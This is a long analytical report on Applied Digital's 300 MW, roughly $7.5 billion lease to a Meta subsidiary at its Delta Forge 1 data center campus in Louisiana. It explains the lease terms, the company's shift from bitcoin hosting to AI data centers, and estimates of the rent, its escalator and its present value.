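# Applied Digital's $7.5 billion lease at Delta Forge 1: how to judge what it is worth

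## The lease and the terms needed to read it

Delta Forge 1 is a data center campus under construction near Boyce, Louisiana. On 23 April 2026 its developer, Applied Digital, announced that a large technology company had agreed to rent 300 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity there for about 15 years, in a deal worth about $7.5 billion. Applied Digital did not name the tenant then, but in a filing of 7 December 2026 it identified the tenant as a subsidiary of Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, according to *Applied Digital subsidiary proposes $1.49B senior secured notes due 2031* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated digest of the filing.

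Applied Digital, founded in 2021 and based in Dallas, designs, builds, owns and runs data centers, the buildings that house, power and cool large numbers of computers. It started out hosting machines that mine bitcoin and now builds mainly for companies that train and run AI models.

In the April announcement, Applied Digital (2026) described a lease with a "high investment-grade" US hyperscaler and said it expected operations to begin in mid-2027. A hyperscaler is a company that runs computing at very large scale, such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Investment grade means a credit rating of BBB- or Baa3 or higher, which indicates a low risk of default. Applied Digital said the lease raised its contracted revenue across three campuses to more than $23 billion, over half of it from investment-grade customers. It also said the tenant was its second investment-grade hyperscaler and its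 third hyperscale tenant overall.

Those totals agree with the lease-by-lease table in Applied Digital's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that a listed US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The table lists about $11 billion from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, at the Polaris Forge 1 campus in North Dakota, and about $5 billion from an unnamed investment-grade hyperscaler at Polaris Forge 2, in the same state. With the $7.5 billion for Delta Forge 1, the total is $23.5 billion, of which the two investment-grade tenants owe about 53%. CoreWeave is evidently the third "hyperscale tenant", so Applied Digital uses "hyperscale" more loosely than most people would.

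### Two leases, two buildings

Applied Digital's annual report describes two leases, although the April release mentions a single "lease agreement". A subsidiary, APLD AEX-01 LLC, signed one on 20 April, and a sister company, APLD AEX-02 LLC, signed the other on 22 April. (Elsewhere the report dates both to 23 April, the day of the announcement, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Together the leases cover the 300 MW, and both have the same hyperscaler as tenant.

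The split matters because each subsidiary is the landlord under its own lease, and lenders can take a claim on one without the other. The December filing, for example, concerns a plan to borrow $1.49 billion for one 150 MW building at Delta Forge 1. That leaves 150 MW for the second building, about the size of the company's standard design.

*Applied Digital proposes $1.49 billion of notes. The cash has not arrived* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reasonably questions whether the building in the December filing has a tenant. The filing describes the campus as "currently leased", but a lease somewhere on the campus need not cover the new building. According to secwatch.observer, APLD AEX-01 LLC is one of the companies guaranteeing the proposed debt, and it is also the company that signed the lease of 20 April. That lease therefore almost certainly covers the building.

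The same newsletter says that the filing gives no rent, term or date for the first payment, and that neither lease is attached. Most of what follows therefore relies on contract summaries by Applied Digital, the landlord, though these are fairly consistent with one another.

### Why 300 MW and 430 MW can describe the same campus

Data center developers usually quote the size of a lease in megawatts rather than floor area, because electricity is the scarce resource. The figure in the lease is the **critical IT load**, the electrical power available to the tenant's own computers. It is a capacity, so a 300 MW lease does not mean the tenant is using 300 MW. At Delta Forge 1, no computers were due to run before 2027.

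A campus needs more electricity than its computers use. Cooling takes much of the difference, and some goes to lighting or is lost as heat in transformers and other equipment. **Utility power** is the total the grid supplies for everything on the site. The grid connection must also meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, so a developer secures more power than the campus will use on an average day.

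The April announcement gives both kinds of figure but labels only the critical IT load. Applied Digital called Delta Forge 1 a "430 MW AI Factory campus" ("AI factory" is its name for a data center built for AI) and said that the lease covered 300 MW of critical IT load. A reader who compares the two figures will conclude that 130 MW is still unleased. Press coverage did little to prevent this misreading. Quartz (2026) reported 300 MW of critical IT load "at the 430 MW campus", close to the company's phrasing. Miami Herald's *Applied Digital adds $1B in market cap on announcement of lease* called the campus "largely pre-sold", which implies that some of it was unsold.

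Anyone who assumes that another 130 MW is vacant, when it is not, will overvalue the company. At the price of the April lease, that capacity would bring in roughly $3.3 billion over 15 years.

The best clue to what 430 MW means came four weeks later, on 20 May, when Applied Digital (2026) announced a lease with the same hyperscaler at another campus, Polaris Forge 3. The headline quantities were the same, but this time the company explained that the campus draws about 430 MW of utility power to deliver 300 MW to the tenant's computers. It also reported that its four campuses total 1,200 MW of critical IT load, which it labelled "net", and about 1,670 MW of utility power, which it labelled "gross". If Delta Forge 1 accounts for 430 MW of the gross figure, as Polaris Forge 3 does, the other two campuses have about 810 MW of utility power for 600 MW of critical IT load, a ratio of 1.35. The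 ratio at Polaris Forge 3 is 1.43. These ratios are close enough to make it plausible that 430 MW is utility power at Delta Forge 1 too, but they don't prove it.

Applied Digital's other documents show more clearly that the tenant has leased everything the company is building at Delta Forge 1. On 8 April, two weeks before it announced a tenant, Applied Digital (2026) described the site as a 300 MW campus in its quarterly results. In its annual report, the company again calls it "a 300 MW critical IT load campus" and puts the two leases at "an aggregate 300 MW". Comparison with Polaris Forge 3 strongly suggests that the remaining 130 MW is power for cooling and other overheads.

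In its annual report, Applied Digital puts its critical IT load "contracted and operating or under construction" at about 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 MW), but its leases add up to 1,410 MW. The company doesn't explain the gap. Since it describes the whole amount as contracted, generous rounding seems a more likely explanation than unleased data halls in Louisiana.

The $7.5 billion covers only the first 300 MW at Delta Forge 1, though the campus could still grow. Applied Digital counts expansion at its existing campuses among its future projects, and believes that some of them could reach 1 gigawatt or more. Any expansion would need its own power and financing, and a new lease.

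### Fifteen years, and perhaps thirty

The **base term** is the period the tenant has committed to, which is about 15 years at Delta Forge 1. Applied Digital wrote "estimated" in April and "approximately" in the annual report. It has not published exact dates, presumably because they depend on when it hands over each part of the buildings.

According to the annual report, delivery at Delta Forge 1 will run from the first half of 2027 to the first half of 2028, so the "mid-2027" date in the April announcement applies to the first computers, not all 300 MW. If the base term starts at delivery, as is usual, the tenant's commitment will end in 2042 or 2043.

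A **renewal option** gives the tenant the right, but not the obligation, to extend the lease. Each Delta Forge 1 lease has three five-year options, according to the annual report, so the tenant could stay for about 30 years in all. The April release contains nothing about these options.

The options belong to the tenant, so they are worth less to the landlord than their face value suggests. Meta's subsidiary can wait until the early 2040s to decide, when it can see what other space costs and how well a building designed in the mid-2020s suits the machines of that time. It can stay if the terms look cheap, or leave if it no longer wants the building, in which case Applied Digital will have to find another tenant for an ageing data center.

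The $7.5 billion figure for Delta Forge 1 covers only the base term and excludes the options, which can more than double a lease's announced value. The lease at Polaris Forge 3 has the same tenant, 300 MW capacity, three options and base value of about $7.5 billion, but Applied Digital values it at up to $18.2 billion if every option is exercised. Across the four campuses it had leased out by then, the company's total was $31 billion without options and $73 billion with them, and the release gave both figures in its headline. Among the risks listed further down, the company warns that it will receive no further revenue from those leases if customers do not renew.

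### What the tenant owes, and when it may leave

The value of a 15-year commitment to rent depends on the penalty for breaking it. The strongest common form of commitment is **take-or-pay**, under which the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the capacity. If Meta needed less computing and left the data halls unused, its subsidiary would still have to pay.

Applied Digital states in its annual report that each lease in its portfolio, including the one at Delta Forge 1, "is structured on a take-or-pay basis, and is non-cancellable". It adds that a tenant that ends its lease for convenience, meaning because it no longer wants the space, must pay the full remaining value of the contract. A tenant that left a 15-year lease after five years would owe the payments for the remaining ten. Applied Digital uses the term "take-or-pay" for the Polaris Forge 3 leases in its May release but does not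 use it in the April release. This difference does not mean that the tenant in Louisiana got softer terms on this point.

In the same report's risk factors, however, the company warns that "under certain circumstances" tenants may have the right to terminate if construction runs significantly late. It does not say which leases contain such a clause or how long the delay must be, but it acknowledges that it might not find another tenant quickly or on profitable terms. Take-or-pay therefore protects Applied Digital much less against its own delays than against a tenant that changes its mind. Delay is the more immediate risk because the campus had no working building when the leases were signed.

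The same reading applies to **contracted revenue**, the figure at the top of the company's announcements. It is the total rent Applied Digital expects over the base terms of all its signed leases, excluding renewals. (In April the company used "total contracted value" for the single lease and "contracted lease revenue" for the sum, with the same meaning.) Very little of it has been earned. At the end of May 2026, only about 100 MW of the 1,410 MW in the company's table of leases was operating and bringing in revenue.

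The total has grown quickly since April. It was $31 billion in May and about $36.2 billion in the annual report, which dates that figure 31 May even though it includes a lease signed on 5 June. *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease for 150 MW* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the total passed $41 billion after another lease in November. These increases reflect signed leases. To receive the money, the company still has to finish the buildings, and the tenants then have to pay for many years.

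The value of the Delta Forge 1 lease depends on things that its terms leave open. The first is Applied Digital's record, including how it went from hosting bitcoin miners to building for the largest technology companies, and what it has finished so far. The $7.5 billion total also needs to be divided by years and megawatts and compared with the cost of the buildings. A subsidiary of Meta signed the leases, so it matters whether Meta itself has to pay if the subsidiary does not. Applied Digital must also borrow heavily before it collects any rent, on terms that the rent can cover. At Boyce it needs buildings and a power supply by 2027, along with the goodwill of a parish and a state that have their own view of what they were promised and what they gave in return. Later leases, especially Polaris Forge 3, help show whether the price was good. Any effect of the deal should show in the accounts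 and the share price. The final question is what the lease secures for Applied Digital and what it leaves at risk.

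## How Applied Digital moved from hosting bitcoin miners to leasing to AI companies

Applied Digital started in 2021 as Applied Blockchain, a host for bitcoin miners. Miners use specialised computers to compete to add transactions to bitcoin's public ledger, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoin. Electricity is their largest running cost, so they look for cheap power above all. A hosting company finds the power, connects a fairly simple building to it and lets miners plug in their own machines.

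Applied Digital's latest annual report lists two early contracts among its exhibits. The company's hosting subsidiary signed a service agreement with JointHash Holding on 5 July 2021 and an electricity agreement that September with a party whose name is redacted. The business grew to two sites in North Dakota, with 106 MW at Jamestown and 180 MW at Ellendale. The company also had a third site, Garden City, but wrote down its value by $15.4 million in the year to May 2024 and then sold it.

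By August 2022 the company wanted investors to see it as more than a crypto business. Applied Blockchain (2022) announced that it would rename itself Applied Digital because its data centers could also support "high-performance compute", a broad term for work that needs many fast processors at once, including AI. The change took effect on 17 November 2022, when Applied Digital (2022) said the new name better reflected its "broader business offerings". But miners still supplied more than four-fifths of revenue in the fiscal year that ended in May 2024.

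### Two attempts to enter AI

The company tried two routes into AI at the same time. One was a cloud business, which rented space in other firms' data centers, filled it with graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and sold access to them. The other was a new data center at Ellendale for a tenant that would bring its own chips.

The cloud business's revenue grew from about $29 million in fiscal 2024 to about $84 million in fiscal 2025, but the business lost money in both years. When Applied Digital (2025) published its fiscal 2025 results, it was trying to sell the business and left it out of the main figures, which showed a net loss of $161.0 million. A year later it put the business back in, and the net loss for the same twelve months became $233.7 million. The difference implies that the cloud business lost about $73 million that year. The same comparison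 gives a loss of about $75 million for fiscal 2024.

The cloud unit's main problem was the cost of its equipment. In fiscal 2025, depreciation and amortisation outside the company's data center segments came to $117.7 million, well above the cloud unit's revenue. That figure includes some corporate items, but a head office has little to depreciate. GPU rental prices then fell, and Applied Digital attributes a $12.4 million drop in cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 to lower rates.

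Shareholders sued the company in August 2023, accusing it of overstating the profitability of its hosting business and its ability to become a low-cost cloud provider. The court has not ruled on the accusations. In September 2025 it put the case on hold until it decides whether to dismiss it.

The building at Ellendale was a larger gamble, because Applied Digital put more than $1 billion into AI data centers before it had a tenant for any of them. It recorded $207 million of capital spending on them in fiscal 2024 and $977 million in fiscal 2025, and signed its first AI leases on 28 May 2025, three days before fiscal 2025 ended. At the end of that month it had $120.9 million in cash, including restricted cash, and $688.2 million of debt. If no tenant had come, hosting revenue of $144 million a year would have done little to repay that debt.

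### The leases of 2025

The first tenant was CoreWeave, the AI computing company that now rents all of Polaris Forge 1, Applied Digital's campus in Ellendale. The leases of 28 May covered a nearly finished 100 MW building and a second building of 150 MW. Each lease runs for about 15 years, and Applied Digital expected the two to bring in about $7 billion in total. CoreWeave also had an option on another 150 MW, which it exercised that summer. The third lease followed on 28 August and added about $4 billion. Its terms, including the rent and scheduled increases, were to be substantially the same as those of the first two. Together, the three leases account for the 400 MW and $11 billion listed for CoreWeave in Applied Digital's current table of leases.

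Applied Digital also gave CoreWeave warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, in return for signing the leases. According to Applied Digital's annual report, the first two leases came with a warrant for about 13.1 million shares at $7.19 each. That was equal to almost 6% of the shares then outstanding. The third lease came with a warrant for another 8.4 million shares at $10.75 each. CoreWeave soon transferred the warrants to trading firms. It split all of the first one between two firms on 9 June 2025, less than two weeks after receiving it.

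These warrants were a cost to existing shareholders, whose stake shrinks if the holders exercise them. They also suggest how much Applied Digital needed its first AI customer. The company's annual report lists no outstanding warrants for its hyperscaler tenants.

In October 2025 the company leased all 200 MW of Polaris Forge 2, a campus near Harwood, North Dakota, to an investment-grade hyperscaler. This lease also runs for about 15 years and is worth about $5 billion. The tenant has two five-year renewal options, one fewer than the tenants at the other campuses. Applied Digital again started building before it had a signed lease, but this time the lease came about two months after it announced the groundbreaking in August.

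Applied Digital's July 2026 annual report still doesn't name the tenant at Polaris Forge 2 in Harwood. It can't be Meta, because the company describes the Delta Forge 1 tenant, a Meta subsidiary, as a "second" investment-grade hyperscaler. The company also calls Meta's subsidiary "high investment-grade" and the Harwood tenant "investment-grade". The Harwood tenant may therefore have a lower credit rating, but that isn't enough to identify it.

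CoreWeave had already rented an AI building in rural North Dakota, but Applied Digital does not list it as investment grade. The Harwood lease at Polaris Forge 2 showed that a company with stronger credit would rent there too. *Data Center Frontier*'s "300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital's AI Infrastructure Financing Model" argues that Applied Digital's approach depends on tenants that lenders are willing to back. The article treats the Delta Forge 1 lease as proof of the model, but adds that the company still has to turn contracts into working capacity.

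On that test the record is good but short. In July 2025 Applied Digital planned to open the first building, 100 MW, in the last quarter of the year, and it opened in October. The company expected the second building to "come online in mid-2026". Applied Digital (2026) reported in its full-year results that it delivered half of that building, 75 MW, on 30 June 2026, and called this "on schedule". That is fair if the company always meant to deliver the building in phases, but readers of the 2025 release would have expected all 150 MW.

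By July 2026, Applied Digital had delivered 175 MW of AI capacity, all on one campus, for one tenant and in a state where it already operated. Delta Forge 1 is nearly twice that size and is the company's first campus in Louisiana. The company's estimates of build time have also lengthened slightly. In 2025 it said it had cut projected build times from 24 months to between 12 and 14, but its 2026 annual report gives approximately 14 to 18 months for a data center of about 150 MW.

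### What happened to the cloud business

Selling computing had become a sideline that lost money and put Applied Digital in competition with CoreWeave, its own tenant. By the spring of 2025, the board was reviewing its options for the unit. That December the company announced a plan to combine the unit with Ekso Bionics, a listed maker of exoskeletons, wearable devices that add to a person's strength or mobility.

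The deal closed on 5 May 2026. Applied Digital exchanged its whole cloud subsidiary for about 138 million new Ekso shares, and Ekso renamed itself ChronoScale. A month later, ChronoScale announced that it would dispose of the exoskeleton business and keep only the cloud business. In effect, Ekso mainly contributed its listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange.

Applied Digital calls this a "separation", but it still owns about 96% of ChronoScale and has to include ChronoScale's results in its own accounts. Data Center Frontier suggests the split lets the main business concentrate on campuses and power. The split may help managers focus, but Applied Digital's shareholders still bear nearly all of ChronoScale's losses, if it has any. Applied Digital excludes ChronoScale from its "adjusted" figures, so they describe the data center business rather than everything shareholders own.

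The cloud unit's running costs looked lower for most of fiscal 2026 because its assets were classified as held for sale until 15 February 2026, and accounting rules stop depreciation on such assets. However, Applied Digital also took a $59.7 million loss when it wrote the assets down that month.

### Hosting and leasing side by side

Applied Digital now has two main businesses. It is something like a landlord in both, but they differ in almost everything that matters to an investor or lender.

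| | Hosting bitcoin miners | Leasing to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length | Five years, with about one and a half left in July 2026 | About 15 years, plus renewal options |
| If the customer leaves early | It can cut back or end the contract after giving notice | It owes the rest of the contract's value |
| Rough cost per MW | $0.4 million, after depreciation | More than $10 million |
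| Customers | One crypto miner | CoreWeave and two investment-grade hyperscalers |
| Electricity | Applied Digital's costs move with the price | The tenant reimburses Applied Digital |

AI buildings cost Applied Digital far more per MW than bitcoin mining sites, though the available figures are only a rough guide. At the end of May 2026, the company had $113.8 million of assets on its books for its two mining sites, which have 286 MW between them. That is about $0.4 million per MW, though the sites cost more when they were new. The best simple measure of the cost of an AI building is the $1.59 billion Applied Digital borrowed in June 2026 for a single 150 MW building at Polaris Forge 1. The loan comes to $10.6 million per MW, before the company adds any money of its own. Even if the mining sites originally cost twice their book value, an AI building would still cost more than ten times as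 much per MW.

Much of the difference comes from what the machines need. A mining computer that loses power for an hour loses only that hour's earnings. AI tenants want almost continuous service from densely packed chips, so Applied Digital installs liquid cooling, backup generators and duplicate electrical systems. In its annual report, the company warns that service failures can lead to credits against rent and, in some cases after repeated failures, to termination. The leases are therefore "non-cancellable" only as long as Applied Digital meets its obligations.

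The mining customer has much more freedom and may reduce or end its contract at any time, subject to notice and some other terms. In Applied Digital's July 2026 results, chief executive Wes Cummins said the company is paid for capacity, "regardless of where the price of bitcoin trades", as long as the customer is mining. But a miner that can't cover its costs when bitcoin is cheap may stop mining. A year before those results, the company had cited record bitcoin prices as a reason to expect strong demand for hosting. The bitcoin price therefore affects whether Applied Digital will still have a mining customer in two years, even if it may not affect next month's bill.

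Several hosting customers with ties to Applied Digital ended their contracts in the first quarter of fiscal 2025, and revenue from such customers fell by $12.8 million that year. The company also lost revenue when a power outage shut down capacity at the Ellendale mining site in the second half of fiscal 2024. Revenue was $20.4 million higher the next year, when the site ran at full capacity.

The two businesses also handle electricity prices differently. Hosting revenue rose in fiscal 2025, but the company's hosting costs fell by 5%, mainly because it paid less for energy. If energy prices rose, the company would bear the increase unless its contract allowed it to charge the miner more. At Jamestown, it had to buy at least another $19.2 million of energy services over roughly eight months from the end of May 2026, so it could owe money for power even if its customer left.

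In AI leasing, the tenant pays for power on top of the rent. Applied Digital had $8.1 million of quarterly revenue from "power pass-through" and other extras, according to MarketBeat's summary of an April 2026 investor call. For the full year, it collected $14.9 million in "tenant recoveries" and reported the same amount in reimbursable expenses, so it made no profit on them. These figures come from CoreWeave's first building, the only one that was operating. Applied Digital leaves these reimbursements out of its schedule of minimum payments for all its AI leases, which suggests that Meta's subsidiary will also pay for its own electricity in Louisiana.

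Hosting still has a higher return on assets than AI leasing, but this is a poor guide to which business is better, because the mining sites are partly written off and most of the AI assets were unfinished buildings or cash set aside to build them. In its April results, Applied Digital (2026) called hosting the business with the highest return on assets. Over fiscal 2026, hosting made a segment profit of $48.3 million, equal to 42% of its year-end assets, while AI leasing made $39.1 million on $9.0 billion of assets.

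The better argument for leasing is that it can grow, because a lender can rely on 15 years of rent from a tenant with strong credit but not on a miner that may leave after giving notice. Applied Digital has invested accordingly, spending about $3.0 billion on AI data centers in fiscal 2026 and essentially nothing on the mining sites.

### How much of the bitcoin business remains

The table gives Applied Digital's revenue for the last three fiscal years, which end on 31 May. The cloud column is total revenue minus the two data center segments, and for 2026 it includes a few weeks of revenue from Ekso's cloud-era parent company.

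| Fiscal year | Bitcoin hosting | AI data centers | Cloud | Total | Hosting's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $136.6 million | none | $29.0 million | $165.6 million | 83% |
| 2025 | $144.2 million | none | $84.4 million | $228.6 million | 63% |
| 2026 | $154.4 million | $385.3 million | $71.6 million | $611.3 million | 25% |

Older documents give lower totals for 2024 and 2025, $136.6 million and $144.2 million, because they exclude the cloud business.

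Bitcoin hosting revenue rose in both years, and its share of total revenue fell only because the company began earning AI revenue. Excluding losses and gains from the sale of Garden City, the segment's profit also rose, from about $20 million in fiscal 2024 to $39 million in 2025 and $48 million in 2026.

The AI figure for 2026 makes the change look more complete than it was. Of the $385.3 million, $270.6 million came from **tenant fit-out**, installation work that Applied Digital does for a tenant and bills once. That work cost $258.1 million, so it left little profit. **Base rent**, the recurring payment for space and power capacity, was only $99.8 million. Over the full year, Applied Digital still took in about 50% more from its bitcoin customer than it did in rent from CoreWeave.

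By the end of the year, the first AI building was earning rent for full quarters and bringing in more than the mining sites. From March to May 2026, its base rent was $44.1 million, compared with $37.3 million from the mining sites, which have almost three times its capacity. The miner's contract runs until about the start of 2028. By then, if construction goes to plan, Meta's subsidiary will be paying rent on much of Delta Forge 1.

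## What $7.5 billion over 15 years comes to

Applied Digital has published a total for the Delta Forge 1 leases, about $7.5 billion, but no yearly rent. The yearly figures below are estimates calculated from the company's published totals, not from the contracts.

Split evenly over 15 years, $7.5 billion is $500 million a year. For 300 MW of critical IT load, that is about $1.67 million per MW per year. Landlords usually quote data center rents per kilowatt (kW) per month, which works out to an average of about $139 here. If Applied Digital rounded its total to the nearest $100 million, the rounding changes this figure by less than a dollar.

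Long leases usually contain an **escalator**, a clause that raises the rent each year by a set percentage or formula. If this lease has one, the tenant pays less than the $500 million average in the early years and more later.

### How fast the rent probably rises

Applied Digital has not published a rent escalator for Delta Forge 1, but its figures for Polaris Forge 3 allow an estimate. The Polaris Forge 3 lease has the same tenant, capacity, base term and base value, and the company also gave a total of $18.2 billion for the full 30 years. Subtracting the $7.5 billion for the base term leaves $10.7 billion for the 15 renewal years, or 1.427 times the rent of the first 15.

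Suppose the rent grows at one constant rate, g, for all 30 years. The rent in each renewal year is then (1 + g)^15 times the rent 15 years earlier, and the two 15-year totals must have the same ratio:

(1 + g)^15 = 18.2 / 7.5 − 1 = 1.427

The fifteenth root of 1.427 is about 1.024, so g is about 2.4%. The first year's rent, R, is the amount that makes 15 growing payments add up to $7.5 billion:

R = $7.5 billion × g / ((1 + g)^15 − 1) = about $421 million

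On this estimate, Meta's subsidiary would pay about $117 per kW per month in the first year and $163 in the fifteenth, when the yearly rent would be $587 million. The yearly rent would first exceed the $500 million average in the ninth year.

This applies to Delta Forge 1 only if the tenant agreed to the same increases there. That seems likely, since it signed the two deals a month apart and they match on every major term Applied Digital has published.

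The assumption of a constant rate is weaker. The rent could rise by 3% a year during the base term and then drop by about 6% when the first renewal begins, and the 30-year total would still be $18.2 billion. The method would not work if renewal rents followed the market, because the $18.2 billion would then include a forecast. But Applied Digital describes its 30-year figures as what it would receive if tenants renew "in accordance with their terms", which suggests that the contracts already fix the rent. Rounding matters less, since it leaves g between 2.3% and 2.5%.

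Applied Digital's first two CoreWeave leases help to test the estimate. The company's accounts for fiscal 2025 list the minimum payments due under them (Applied Digital, 2025). Once both buildings are in full use, the payments rise by 3.0% a year, from $372.1 million in fiscal 2028 to $383.3 million and then $394.8 million. About 11 years of the leases remain after that, and continued 3% growth would bring the payments for those years to about the $5.2 billion listed. So the company does write leases with payments that rise at a constant rate, though the CoreWeave rate is a little higher than 2.4%.

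The other test is the company-wide total of $73 billion, which in May covered four campuses with all their renewal options. If rent rose 2.4% a year at every campus, the total would be about $72.6 billion. If it rose 3% a year for CoreWeave and 2.4% for everyone else, the total would be about $74.0 billion. The campus totals are too rounded to show which is right, but they make an annual increase far above 3% in Louisiana unlikely.

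### What the rent is worth when it starts

A dollar received in 2042 is worth less than one received in 2027, because the recipient can invest the earlier dollar in the meantime. **Present value** adjusts for this by shrinking each future payment at a yearly discount rate. At 7%, a dollar due in 15 years is worth 36 cents now.

For rent that grows at rate g, with a discount rate r and payment at the end of each year, the present value of the base term is:

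PV = R / (r − g) × [1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^15]

With R at $421 million, g at 2.4% and r at 7%, the result is about $4.4 billion. Tenants normally pay through the year rather than at the end of it, which raises the value to almost $4.6 billion. So on the day the rent starts, the $7.5 billion is worth roughly 60% of its face value.

The 7% rate affects the answer more than anything else in the formula. A sensible guide to it is what lenders charge Applied Digital for buildings with signed tenants. According to Applied Digital, its subsidiaries borrowed at 6.75% in March 2026 for Polaris Forge 2, which has an investment-grade tenant, and at 7% in June for the third CoreWeave building. The rate for the first two CoreWeave buildings was 9.25% in November 2025. A rate near 7% therefore suits a tenant with strong credit, and 9.25% gives the value of the same rent to someone who trusts the tenant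 or the builder less.

| Yearly increase | First-year rent | First-year rent per kW-month | Rent in year 15 | Present value at 7% | Present value at 9.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $139 | $500 million | $4.55 billion | $3.97 billion |
| 2.4% | $421 million | $117 | $587 million | $4.42 billion | $3.82 billion |
| 3% | $403 million | $112 | $610 million | $4.39 billion | $3.79 billion |

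The table assumes payment at the end of each year. An error in the escalator barely changes the present value, because the total is fixed at $7.5 billion and the escalator only moves rent between earlier and later years. Raising the discount rate from 7% to 9.25% lowers the present value by about $600 million.

These values are as of the start of rent, but the tenant signed in April 2026. On the company's schedule, rent on the average megawatt starts about a year and a half after signing. Discounting for that wait at 7% a year lowers the value by about another 10%, to between $4.0 billion and $4.1 billion at signing. None of these figures subtract the landlord's costs, the largest of which is billions of dollars for the buildings.

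### What the rent covers

The $7.5 billion is probably almost all base rent. The best evidence again comes from the first two CoreWeave leases, which Applied Digital announced as worth about $7 billion. The minimum payments for those leases in its accounts add up to $6.76 billion, excluding reimbursed expenses. Reimbursements in fiscal 2026 equalled about 15% of base rent. If Applied Digital had included them at that rate, the total would have been almost $7.8 billion. If it calculated the Delta Forge 1 total the same way, the tenant pays for electricity on top of the $7.5 billion.

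Tenants do not reimburse everything, and Applied Digital pays the remaining costs out of the rent. In fiscal 2026, when it had $99.8 million of base rent, it spent:

- $8.5 million on property operating costs that it could not recover from the tenant
- $0.7 million on property insurance
- $0.2 million on property tax

That left 91% of the rent, a share the company calls its net operating income margin. The same margin at Delta Forge 1 would leave about $380 million of the first year's rent, before interest, depreciation and head-office costs.

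A 91% margin may be too optimistic for a whole lease. It comes from one new building in its first months of operation, when little needs repair, but pumps, batteries and cooling equipment wear out over 15 years. Applied Digital does not itemise the $8.5 million or explain who pays for major replacements, which could matter a good deal by the late 2030s. Property tax in Louisiana will also depend on local arrangements unrelated to those in North Dakota. If the landlord's unreimbursed costs rise faster than the escalator, the margin will shrink a little each year.

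CBRE's *State of the Market* (2026), a survey by a large property-services firm, describes a market shift towards "triple-net" leases, in which the tenant rather than the landlord pays for taxes, insurance and the upkeep of shared areas. Applied Digital's leases seem close to that model, though the company still bears some costs itself.

The $7.5 billion probably also excludes tenant fit-out and the monthly fees Applied Digital charges for network connections inside its buildings. Applied Digital's markup on fit-out was only about 5% in fiscal 2026, so a large fit-out order from Meta's subsidiary could add hundreds of millions of dollars to first-year revenue at Delta Forge 1 without making the lease much more valuable.

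### When the rent starts, and how it will look in the accounts

Applied Digital begins to record rent when a property is ready for use and the tenant takes possession or control of it. The cash may arrive on a different schedule if the lease includes rent-free months. These are common in commercial property, but the company has not disclosed any for Delta Forge 1.

The rent will build up in stages as Applied Digital hands over the buildings. On its current schedule, 2029 is the first calendar year in which all 300 MW are certain to generate rent for the full year. A forecast that adds $500 million in 2027 therefore counts the full annual rent well over a year too early.

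Under accounting rules, Applied Digital spreads the minimum rent evenly over the lease term, as long as it expects to collect substantially all of it. With a 2.4% escalator, it would record about $500 million of revenue in the first full year but be owed only about $421 million in cash rent. The $79 million difference would appear on its balance sheet as an asset, which later payments would gradually use up. Reported revenue from Delta Forge 1 would be higher than cash rent for the first eight years and lower for the last seven. Lenders will care more about the $421 million because Applied Digital needs cash to pay interest.

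### When the tenant could pay less or leave

Take-or-pay terms require the tenant to pay even if it no longer wants the space. The tenant's more important ways out of the lease depend on Applied Digital's own performance. The company describes them for its leases in general, and the Delta Forge 1 contracts may differ in detail.

The earliest risk is late delivery. If Applied Digital does not finish a building on time, a tenant may be able to "seek damages or penalties," in addition to its right to terminate after a significant delay. The company does not give amounts or deadlines. Even without a penalty, if all 300 MW were six months late and the 15 years began six months later, the present value of the rent would fall by about $150 million at a 7% discount rate. Applied Digital would also pay six more months of interest with no rent to cover it.

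After delivery, the main risk is poor service, which can lead to rent credits and, in some cases, termination. Credits for a bad month are unlikely to reduce the $7.5 billion total much, but termination would, since a tenant that left because of the landlord's failures would presumably not owe the remaining rent.

Applied Digital warns in its annual report that if customers use their equipment less or stop using its facilities, it may be "compelled to lower our lease prices in some instances". A take-or-pay contract gives the tenant no right to a lower rent, but a landlord with three AI customers may prefer a discount to a lawsuit, particularly if it hopes to sign more leases with the same tenant. This risk looks remote at Delta Forge 1 while computing is scarce, but the scarcity may not last the full 15 years.

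CBRE uses "take-or-pay" more narrowly, for clauses that make tenants pay for a minimum share of their reserved electricity, usually 60% to 85%, even if they use less. Applied Digital uses the term for the whole lease. It has not said whether Meta's subsidiary must also pay for a minimum amount of electricity, so it is unclear who would bear the cost of reserved power if the data halls were half empty.

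### How the rent compares with the market

CBRE's best-known price is for much smaller leases, of 250 to 500 kW. Its *State of the Market* for the second half of 2025 put the average asking rate for that size in the main US markets at $196.25 per kW per month. CBRE then reported a 4.3% rise in the first half of 2026, which would bring the rate to about $205. In its *Midyear Outlook*, CBRE expected the rate to go above $215.

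The estimated first-year rent at Delta Forge 1 is about 43% below $205, and the 15-year average is about 32% below it. The gap does not show that Applied Digital charged too little, because Meta's subsidiary is renting at least 600 times as much capacity as the tenants in that price band, and CBRE notes that larger requirements "price separately". CBRE's figures are also asking rates in established markets, whereas the Delta Forge 1 rent is a signed price in rural Louisiana. Under the traditional lease, the landlord pays more of the taxes and upkeep, so part of CBRE's rate covers costs that Applied Digital may pass on.

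Changes in price are easier to compare than levels, because CBRE tracks leases above 10 MW as a separate group. Asking rates for that group rose 6.7% in the first half of 2026, when the Delta Forge 1 tenant signed. A 6.7% higher rent would add about $500 million to the Delta Forge 1 total, so signing a few months earlier or later can change a lease's value substantially. The increases varied widely by market. Rates for large leases rose 19% around New York and 14.5% in Atlanta, but only 1.5% in Northern Virginia and not at all in Silicon Valley, where CBRE saw few deals.

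Landlords were in a strong position that spring, with only 1.4% of space vacant in the main markets, so Applied Digital could perhaps have negotiated a higher price. But it had been building at Delta Forge 1 since January without a tenant, and a 15-year commitment from a company with excellent credit makes the buildings much easier to finance. CBRE reports that owners are becoming choosier about their tenants' credit. Some discount for a tenant like Meta's subsidiary is reasonable, but its size is guesswork without a dollar benchmark for leases of several hundred megawatts. Leases of similar size are a better test of the price than CBRE's small-tenant rate.

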